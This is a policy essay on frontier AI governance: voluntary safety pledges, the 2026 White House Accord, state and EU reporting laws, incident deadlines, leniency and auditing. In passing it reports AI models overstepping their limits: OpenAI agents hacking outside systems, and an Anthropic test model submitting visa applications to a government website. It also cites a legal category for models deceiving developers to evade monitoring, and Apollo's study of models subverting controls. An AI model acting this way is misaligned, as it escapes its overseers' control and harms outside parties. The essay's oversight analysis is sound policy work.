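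The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, and companies that signed earlier tended to score better. This is probably because large companies with established safety teams both signed early and had more to report. A supporter of easy entry could argue instead that membership improves conduct over time. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't separate the two explanations. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories of future pledges publish a report after six months, partly to clarify what they did that they would not have done anyway, which is the information needed to measure depth in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense.

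The wording weakened the pledge further. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company some way behind the leaders could release new models that the pledge didn't cover. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best model.

The pledge was supposed to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. Three years later there is still no such federal law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump opposes one and Congress is at an impasse. The case for easy entry depends on the terms tightening later. California and the EU have passed their own laws, but at the federal level the terms have not tightened, and easy entry has so far led mainly to another voluntary pledge.

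### The Chinese commitments and the Hiroshima framework

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body with close ties to the Chinese government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their models. These commitments resemble the Seoul ones, but the companies did not promise to publish a safety framework by a fixed date.

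A month later DeepSeek released R1 with a detailed technical paper that contained almost nothing on safety testing. It disclosed more when it sought publication in *Nature*, which could have rejected the paper. In response to the referees, DeepSeek added details about its training data and the model's safety, and *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version in September 2025.

This is one of the few cases in which disclosure was a condition of admission, and DeepSeek met it, although it did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey a year later. A single scientific paper is weak evidence about safety regimes, because publication in *Nature* brings prestige that no AI pledge can yet match, and the referees wanted to know about one model, not about the company's conduct.

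In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers, through what they call the Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a framework for developers to report voluntarily on how they follow the code. They answer a common questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers without checking that they are true. About 20 organisations reported in the first round, from Google and OpenAI to some very small firms. xAI did not report, and strict entry terms do not explain its absence, because the terms are very easy to meet.

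Participants in the Hiroshima framework opposed any ranking of their reports. Their objection is understandable, because a ranking might place an organisation that candidly described a weak process below one that described a similar process in flattering terms. Without a comparison, though, readers have to work through long written answers to discover that one developer tests for much less than another, and developers face few consequences for a poor answer. The participants' view also matters more in a voluntary scheme, because those who dislike a change can stop reporting.

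### The White House Accord

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes a voluntary framework that lets the government review frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others accepted it at a White House meeting in August 2026. The administration does not plan to publish the framework, or even the thresholds that determine which models it covers, and smaller AI companies are unhappy about this. Confidential entry terms are harder to defend than confidential review, because a company outside the framework can't tell what it would have to do to join, and the public can't tell when a member has broken the rules.

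Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Its public terms fit on a single page. The companies' signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI.

The companies largely wrote the terms themselves. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that Zuckerberg began thinking about a pact at a state dinner the week before it was agreed. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that he circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it, and that Huang helped gather support. By some accounts, Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

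Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed. The guest list was much longer than the list of signatories. Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch*, counted 31 people who had accepted, including the heads of the chipmakers AMD and Broadcom. Most of the other guests were officials, investors or executives of companies that do not train frontier models, so the missing signatures that matter are Microsoft's and Amazon's. Both companies published a Seoul framework and were among the six highest scorers on the 2023 pledges, so staying out of the Accord is evidently no sign that a company is unusually lax.

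The Accord calls for four layers of controls, each of which Mascellino describes. The September text gave no dates, but the companies agreed to some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists all the agreed dates.

| Layer | What the company should do | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
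| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds | Team in place by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
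| Board committee | Oversee the work, receive reports from the team and the auditors, and ensure that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The December statement lists SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, instead of xAI, which appeared in the September reports. It is also firmer about some dates than others. The companies agreed to hire an auditor, but The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet. The roadmap concerns controls in "critical areas", but *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that nobody has yet defined these areas.

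A company that misses a date faces no penalty. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but he also told reporters how hard it is for outsiders to get into such complex models, even though the pledge depends on outside auditors. According to the text, the measures may one day become law. Basu reports that Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development, called the Accord only "a start".

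How much the Accord changes depends on the company. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six already followed several of its practices. Anthropic was already working with METR. xAI may have further to go, but outsiders still don't know whether it has a safety team, so they can't tell whether its promise to form one by the end of the year will change anything.

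The internal team and the board committee respond to a real weakness. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Staff who find a fault need to be able to report it to someone above the executives, and an independent board committee could be required to hear them. But if the committee ignored them, nobody outside the company would be in a position to object.

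Opinions of the Accord differ mostly over whether self-regulation can work at all. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Accord a positive step in many ways, though one that leaves questions open. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks.

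Wheeler's objection seems right, and the December dates do not resolve it. They are deadlines for hiring an auditor, but the company still chooses the auditor, who reports to the company's own board, and nobody has fixed what the auditor must examine. So an outsider might learn that a company had broken its word, but no outside body would be responsible for acting on it.

By early December 2026, no signatory had reported a completed audit under the Accord. METR's November assessment of Anthropic came closest, but it did not test whether the Accord's controls work. METR also began reviewing the company before the Accord existed, so little of that work can be attributed to the pledge.

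### Entry terms the record supports

These pledges give little reason to admit a company on its signature alone. They better support probation, in which a company joins easily but stays only if it delivers specific things on time. Probation preserves contact with the company, the main advantage of early entry, and makes the company earn the credit that comes with membership.

The first deliverable should have a date and be easy to recognise. The safety framework that companies promised in Seoul met both conditions, and several companies produced theirs just before the deadline. The signatories of the Accord, by contrast, went nine weeks without a deadline. Wang and colleagues also advise matching commitments to what a company does, so that a firm that trains no models does not promise to protect model weights. For a secretive frontier developer, a reasonable first set of commitments might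 be a safety framework, a named contact for incidents, and a report after six months on how it has carried out each promise.

The company should also describe its existing practices when it joins. It can do so in confidence, since the description is for a later reviewer to compare against. Such a baseline would have shown whether the 2023 signatories changed their conduct, and it would answer the same question about xAI's safety team.

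The terms should name the body that will receive these documents before anyone signs. METR could check uninvited that frameworks exist because they are online, but checking that a company follows its framework requires access to records and staff. A secretive company may reasonably insist that the checker keep the details private, but the checker should be free to publish whether each item arrived on time and whether the company refused to answer any questions. The company should not be able to choose the checker on its own or narrow the questions after it joins.

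Membership should lapse if a deliverable is still missing after a short grace period. No company has lost its place under any of the pledges described here, and the six Seoul signatories without a framework remain signatories. The best evidence that expulsion helps comes from other industries. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four trade-association programmes. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, tended to attract that industry's more polluting firms, whereas a forestry programme that expelled members for non-compliance tended to attract cleaner ones. The comparison covers few programmes, and the two industries differ in other ways. Automatic expulsion would probably work better than a vote, because members that expect to miss a deadline themselves have a reason to be lenient.

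Expulsion only works as a sanction if a company wants to stay in. Microsoft and Amazon have declined to join the Accord without any obvious disadvantage, which suggests that membership is not yet worth much. A government could make it more valuable by giving members earlier warning of threats or a faster route through its own reviews. An expelled company will still have incidents, though, so the regime should keep accepting its reports of them.

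## Writing reporting duties a secretive company can meet

A statute applies whether or not companies agree to join, but its drafters must decide which companies it covers, what those companies report, to whom and how quickly, and what they may redact. A company that publishes little can meet most of these duties if it can send the sensitive parts to officials instead of publishing them.

Three American states and the European Union have written duties of this kind. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed a first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence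 Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) phases in its main duties in 2027 and 2028. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission |
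| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | None |
| Published | Safety framework; report with each new model | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where needed |
| Sent to officials | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | As in California, plus a statement of owners and contacts | As in New York | Under the Code, the full framework, a report on each model, and incident reports |
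| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS's comparison of these laws with several bills and pledges, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice passed. The state laws are therefore shallow, by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's test, for a company like Anthropic, which already had a framework, but they require more of a developer that had been publishing little.

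### Who is covered

The three states use the same two tiers. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must report critical incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, and publish a basic report when they release a model, with items such as the release date and supported languages.

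California added its revenue test late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection first proposed a threshold of $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. The committee's later analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the increase to $500 million among several changes that addressed objections from the bill's opponents.

A large public company such as Alphabet, Google's parent, is easy to classify. Its revenue is hundreds of times the threshold, and although Google does not publish its compute figures, its largest models almost certainly pass 10^26 FLOP. The affiliate rule also stops a company from escaping by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales.

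A well-funded laboratory with no product is a harder case. Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars, but under its founding plan it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. If it trained a model above the compute threshold, it would become a frontier developer in all three states, but with no revenue and no large parent it would not count as a large frontier developer. It would not have to provide a safety framework or a summary of the risks from using its model internally. It would still have to report a critical incident, but these laws fine only large frontier developers for failing to report one.

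New York's original law might have covered such a laboratory. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the revenue-based one. Accountants already measure revenue, but it is a poor guide to danger and not a very good guide to whether a company can afford compliance. A laboratory that spends $500 million on training can presumably afford to write a safety framework, even if its revenue is low. It would be better to cover any developer that passes a threshold for either revenue or spending on compute.

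DeepSeek, a foreign developer of open-weight models, probably falls outside the state laws for another reason. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token of training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model on which it built R1:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. Revenue would not have changed the result. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, but the same calculation for its largest open-weight Qwen3 model gives about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is also below both thresholds. Newer models may use much more compute.

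Releasing open weights or being based elsewhere does not exempt a company from the state laws. All three define deployment to include letting others copy or modify a model, so an open-weight release counts. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. The law firm counts only a handful of models above 10^26 FLOP today but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The thresholds will therefore cover more models even if legislators do not change them.

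The EU has a more direct remedy. As CSIS notes, its authorities can designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk, the Act's term for a risk with a large impact across the EU. Even without designation, a developer such as DeepSeek must publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy. The Act excuses most open-weight models from some technical documentation, but not if they pose a systemic risk. But it mostly applies to models that a company places on the European market, so a laboratory with no product would largely escape it too.

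California's legislators removed a power that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a company, which matters when developers keep their compute figures secret. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will. New York and Illinois will require large frontier developers to file a statement of their owners and contacts. Both states will publish a list of the developers that have filed, while California has no such register. A reporter who suspects that a company belongs on a list can then ask why it is missing.

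### What goes to the public and what goes to officials

A large frontier developer in any of the three states must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework covers ten topics, from the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous to the security of unreleased weights. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can contain all of this, so a company that already writes good ones has little extra work.

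The California committee observed that SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for these frameworks. Because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to keep the framework vague. "We will assess cyber risks where appropriate" is much easier to keep than a promise to run a named test before every release. The New York State Senate requires a description "in detail" of how the developer handles each topic, whereas California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. New York's wording might help a little, but a list of minimum contents would help more.

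The state laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless a statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This ban supplies one condition that the economic model of disclosure assumed, that sellers may stay silent but cannot lie. It should make a secretive company's few published claims more informative, although someone still has to find evidence that a claim is false.

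The most sensitive material concerns models that a company uses only internally. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the risk assessments of these models public. The final version instead requires companies to send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence, normally every three months. New York and Illinois adopted the same arrangement. This is a reasonable compromise for a secretive company, since the public doesn't see the assessments but officials receive information that most developers had never given them.

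A company that does little to assess internal risk can still comply while reporting little, because the duty is to send a summary of "any assessment" of that risk. Its framework must describe how it assesses such risks, but the company writes the framework. In California the company can also replace the quarterly schedule with another reasonable one by telling the office in writing. The Illinois General Assembly and New York require the agency to agree to such a change.

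The EU AI Act covers internal models less fully. Its recitals exclude a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. Signatories of the Code must consider risks during development, but only for models they intend to put on the market. A company that kept its best model for its own research could therefore have to send California a quarterly summary without having to report anything to the AI Office.

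Under the Code, however, the AI Office receives more information about models that reach the market. A signatory gives it the whole framework and, before release, a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The company publishes summaries only where others need them to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may leave out sensitive commercial information. California relies more on the public documents, and its officials receive only incident reports and summaries of internal risk.

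All three states exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risk from their public-records laws, and tell the agencies to restrict access to the summaries. But officials may share incident reports with other parts of government. California officials must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets, while New York officials may consider it but don't have to.

Two of the texts also seem to cite the wrong section. New York exempts reports on internal risk made under section 1421, but the duty to make them is in section 1422. Illinois exempts employees' reports made under section 30, but its whistleblower protections are in section 20. A court would probably read both as the legislators intended, but a nervous company's lawyers will find such errors, and legislators could correct them in a sentence.

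### Who signed the EU Code

The Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025, after a drafting process that involved developers, academics and advocacy groups. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the third is only for developers of models with systemic risk. When the Commission first published the list of signatories that August, it had about two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no major Chinese developer.

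xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. This is surprising for a company that came joint last in the transparency index, because that chapter demands the most work. But most of what it demands goes to the AI Office in confidence. The transparency chapter also involves a good deal of confidential documentation, so a dislike of publicity doesn't fully explain the choice. The two chapters that xAI refused both deal with training data, which is also the subject of its lawsuit in California. xAI seems willing to tell a regulator how it manages severe risks but not to commit itself on where its data comes from.

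Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went well beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means. xAI must do the same for the two chapters it didn't sign. The Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code and explain the gaps, and warns that they may receive more requests for information than signatories.

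This is a sensible way to treat a company that objects to a particular procedure. The company may propose its own, but it must explain why that is good enough. The arrangement also gives signatories a more predictable relationship with their regulator, a benefit the Seoul pledge lacked. But it works only if the AI Office has enough technical staff to judge the alternatives, and a secretive company might well propose its own procedure because officials would have less to compare it with.

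### How fast a company must report an incident

In California a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York and Illinois keep the 24-hour rule but shorten the ordinary deadline to 72 hours. The Code sets deadlines by type of harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and 15 for serious damage to health or property.

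When a reporting period starts may matter as much as how long it lasts. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start as soon as the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but understood its significance only in July. If such an episode met the legal definition of an incident, OpenAI could argue in California that the 15 days started in July. New York's officials could argue that the 72 hours started in May, because the facts available then were enough to support a reasonable belief.

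The episode may not have met the definition, however. The states define four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
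- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first and third categories were once broader. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that late amendments limited some categories to events that actually cause harm. When OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, no injuries were reported and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the fourth category could apply, and lawyers could dispute whether getting around a network restriction counts as deception.

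An incident at Anthropic fits the definitions even less well. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports, citing an official, that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Nobody processed them, and the model compromised no government systems. Anthropic told the department on 8 October and published a report on this and other incidents the next day. Even if all three state laws had been in force, none would clearly have required a report unless the model had also deceived Anthropic.

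Officials would most like to hear about these events early, because they show how controls fail while the damage is still small. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on carrying out SB 53, advises California to make sure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents and to settle how officials will triage it. It would also be useful to add a fifth category for incidents in which a model enters or acts on an outside system without permission, whether or not anyone is harmed. Companies would then file more reports, many of them trivial, so a short form and a longer deadline would make sense for this category.

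The existing reports are short too. The states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. This suits a secretive company and a 72-hour deadline, when a company may know little more. But the laws let the developer choose whether to amend the report later and don't require a final account of the cause. New York's office can issue regulations requiring more information after an incident. The Code already expects regular updates and a final report within 60 days after the problem is resolved.

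The public will learn very little from these filings. California's emergency office must publish an anonymised summary each year, and the first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first report follows in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Because there are so few frontier developers, the offices may have to leave out most of the detail to keep companies anonymous.

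### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that President Trump had set up in late September, responded to Anthropic's disclosure within a day. According to Aydogan, it said that AI companies had to disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models, and called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. It specified no penalties or means of enforcement. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the instruction as covering "any instances of rogue behavior", which is far broader than the states' four categories.

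The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and two other officials, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes their warning that delayed notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". Michael, a defence official, is to build a system for laboratories to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. It has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

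In October, a company would have struggled to know how to obey, because the demand gave no definition of an incident comparable to the states', no deadline in days and no published form. An unusually open company may report everything anyway, and Anthropic made its disclosure before the demand. But a secretive company can decide that an episode was an ordinary software fault and tell nobody, without clearly breaking any rule.

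A finished federal system could still let a company report an incident once instead of four times. All three states allow a company to meet their incident rules by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as at least as strict. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept the federal rules only if they also required equivalent audits. The October statement is too vague to qualify, but a written standard with deadlines might.

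By mid-November, the Force was reportedly encouraging companies to make reports that the administration had called mandatory in October. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a company that sells software-building tools, reports that the Force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. Officials reportedly thought that existing standards for regulatory action might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information. The account rests on one unnamed official, and each agency would have to decide how to apply the advice.

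### Leniency and negligence

Regulators have good reason to reduce fines for companies that report their own incidents, because doing so lowers the extra penalty needed to deter concealment. Suppose a company would pay a $1 million fine for an incident, and regulators discover one in ten hidden incidents. Silence then costs the company $100,000 on average, while reporting costs $1 million, so a company that cares only about money stays silent. The regulator can waive some or all of the fine for companies that report, punish concealment, or do both. Without a waiver, it would need to charge a company caught hiding an incident more than $9 million on top of the original fine to make reporting cheaper. If it waived half the fine for companies that report, an extra penalty of just over $4 million would be enough.

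A full waiver lets a careless company avoid any penalty by confessing. If preventing the incident would have cost $300,000, the company is better off letting it happen and filing a report. A partial waiver preserves some incentive to take care. Companies also worry about bad publicity and lawsuits, which regulators cannot waive, so leniency alone may produce fewer reports than one would expect from the penalties. Confidentiality addresses at least part of that problem.

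American aviation has used a limited form of leniency since the 1970s. Pilots and others can report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. If the aviation regulator later finds out about a violation by other means, it will generally impose no penalty on someone who reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and the finding can still go on the person's record. The example is encouraging, but aviation is not closely comparable to AI. Thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, so their reports reveal patterns, and NASA can hide a pilot's identity much more easily than a state can hide which of a few AI companies had an incident.

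How much negligence a scheme excuses depends on what a company must do to get protection and whom it is protected against. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, was very generous on both counts. A developer would not be liable for critical harms caused by its model if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. The bill would therefore protect a negligent developer, one that failed to take reasonable care but did not consciously ignore the risk, even against the people it injured. The developer could qualify by publishing the two documents before anything went wrong, without reporting any incidents.

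The Force's proposal is narrower. It concerns action by federal agencies, not private lawsuits, and rewards a report of a particular event. But Emergent's account mentions no requirement to fix the cause, no exception for reckless conduct and no deadline for the report, so a company could presumably wait to report until a journalist called and still claim the benefit.

A better version would protect companies that report within a fixed time, preserve the evidence and repair the fault. It would exclude reckless conduct and repeated failures of the same kind, and it would leave victims free to sue. Another option is to protect only the report itself. Congress did roughly this in a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Regulators cannot base enforcement on information they obtained solely through a company's report, but they can act on evidence from elsewhere. This seems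 the safer starting point for AI companies, because it removes a reason to hide an incident without reducing the company's liability for the incident itself. Leniency matters less under the state laws, which punish a company for failing to report an incident, misleading people or breaking its own framework, but not merely for having an incident.

### Redaction and the constitutional objections

A developer may redact the documents it publishes under the three state laws where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. These rules require explanations that many developers did not give researchers. A court could also use the full text to check later whether a company had claimed trade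 secrecy to hide an embarrassing test result.

However, companies don't need anyone's approval to redact, and the laws give officials no routine access to the full text. In Illinois, an independent auditor will see the unredacted versions from 2028. Elsewhere, a company could hide a lot for years before anyone challenged it. The simplest fix would be to require companies to send the receiving office a confidential, unredacted copy of each document. New York's office may already be able to require this, because it can consider making companies send it their frameworks.

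California's law on training data, AB 2013, has no provision like SB 53's for redacting trade secrets and no confidential alternative to publication, so xAI's lawsuit against it tests a harder case than a challenge to SB 53 would. The company argues that publishing a summary would destroy its datasets' value as trade secrets, and that the government would in effect be taking its property without compensation. It also argues that the law compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment.

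The Supreme Court considered the property argument in 1984, when Monsanto objected to the disclosure of data it had submitted to pesticide regulators. The court held that the government could owe compensation for disclosing secrets that companies had submitted under a promise of confidentiality, but it found no taking where a company submitted data knowing that the law allowed disclosure. Drafters should therefore state the terms before companies hand anything over, and then keep them. AB 2013 is slightly vulnerable on this point. Lawmakers passed it in 2024, but according to the legislative summary of the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, it applies to systems released since January 2022. xAI can argue that it assembled some of its data before it had any warning of the duty, though California can answer that the law requires a high-level summary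 and not the data itself.

In free-speech cases, American courts generally let governments require businesses to state plain facts about their products, as on food labels, but are more suspicious of laws that make a company express a view on a contested matter. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, which is now hearing xAI's case, sided with X Corp., another of Elon Musk's companies, against a California law that required social media platforms to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism. The judges thought this went beyond factual disclosure. The number of data points in a training set, or whether the developer bought a licence, looks much more like a plain fact. A published judgement about how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe could be more vulnerable to challenge, so drafters have a reason to ask for tests, dates and results before they ask for opinions.

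The Ninth Circuit had not ruled on xAI's appeal by late November, so the law still applies. A ruling for xAI on trade secrets would probably do limited damage to SB 53 and the laws modelled on it, because they allow redaction. A broad ruling on compelled speech would be more serious. It could threaten the public reports in all three states, and legislators would then have to rely more on confidential filings.

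## Auditing a company on confidential evidence

Officials who receive a confidential filing see only what the company chose to write, and they may lack the staff to judge whether a safety test was any good. An auditor can check the records behind the filing and publish a verdict while keeping the records confidential. Investors already rely on this arrangement when they read an accountant's signed opinion on company ledgers that they rarely see themselves.

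In *Frontier AI Auditing*, auditors verify an AI developer's claims about safety and security and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit covers the whole company, including models it uses only in-house, because these can also cause harm.

### Fixing the claim and agreeing access

If a developer says it ran 200 tests for biological risk on the final version of a model before release, and that the model failed none of them, an auditor can check each part of that statement because each could turn out to be false. An auditor can't test the broader claim that the model is safe. The auditor and the developer also need to agree in advance on what counts as a failure, or the developer can reinterpret a bad result afterwards.

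Real claims are often harder to verify. In November 2026 the evaluator Apollo Research began a pilot at OpenAI on whether models try to subvert the controls their developer places on them. OpenAI's description of the work, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), lists four claims for Apollo to assess. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which is at least partly a matter of record. Another is that strong evaluations do not elicit subversion, which depends on how strong the evaluations are. Cotra's worry that companies make few cleanly verifiable claims applies much more to the claim about evaluations.

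*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of Transluce's access unusually frankly. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also review selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier runs and the company's safety arguments. OpenAI approves the staff beforehand and decides on any request for more access. Transluce may publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

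These terms fall short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce itself says the two are not comparable. Apollo's head of research also complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Apollo may therefore finish its four months without a definite answer. A published statement that the auditor couldn't tell, and why, would still be more informative than a clean verdict on a question narrower than the original one.

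Companies, for their part, worry that giving auditors access may expose their secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. A developer can reasonably ask auditors to work on its premises and on its devices, as OpenAI does with Transluce, but a company that supplies the equipment could also monitor what the auditor looks at.

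### Collecting and sampling records

Auditors should collect original records, since a summary may contain mistakes that only the originals reveal. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR found that the company had counted one missing response as negative when summarising a staff survey. The error seems innocent and was small, but a single response carries more weight in a small survey like this one.

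When there are too many records to read, the auditor takes a random sample. Suppose that ten of the developer's 200 test records describe failures that the company has marked as passes, and that the auditor reads 50. The sample misses all ten only if every one of them is among the 150 records left unread. The chance of that is 150/200 for the first failure, 149/199 for the next if the first was missed, and so on:

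(150/200) × (149/199) × … × (141/191) ≈ 0.05

The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. The auditor must choose the records, and the company must not know the choice in advance.

A clean sample makes more than about ten failures unlikely, but it doesn't rule out fewer. If the company had hidden a single failure, a sample of 50 would include it only a quarter of the time, and the auditor would have to read 190 records to have a 95% chance of finding it. Even one failure may matter when the test concerns a virus, so the auditor should read every record of the most serious tests and sample the rest. The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every failure they read. If there were ten failures and the auditor noticed only half of those they read, a sample of 50 would give about a 74% chance of catching at least one.

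The largest weakness is the assumption that the company has handed over all 200 records. If it first removes eight of the ten failures, the same sample will find at least one of the remaining two only about 45% of the time. If it removes all ten, no sample of any size will find a failure.

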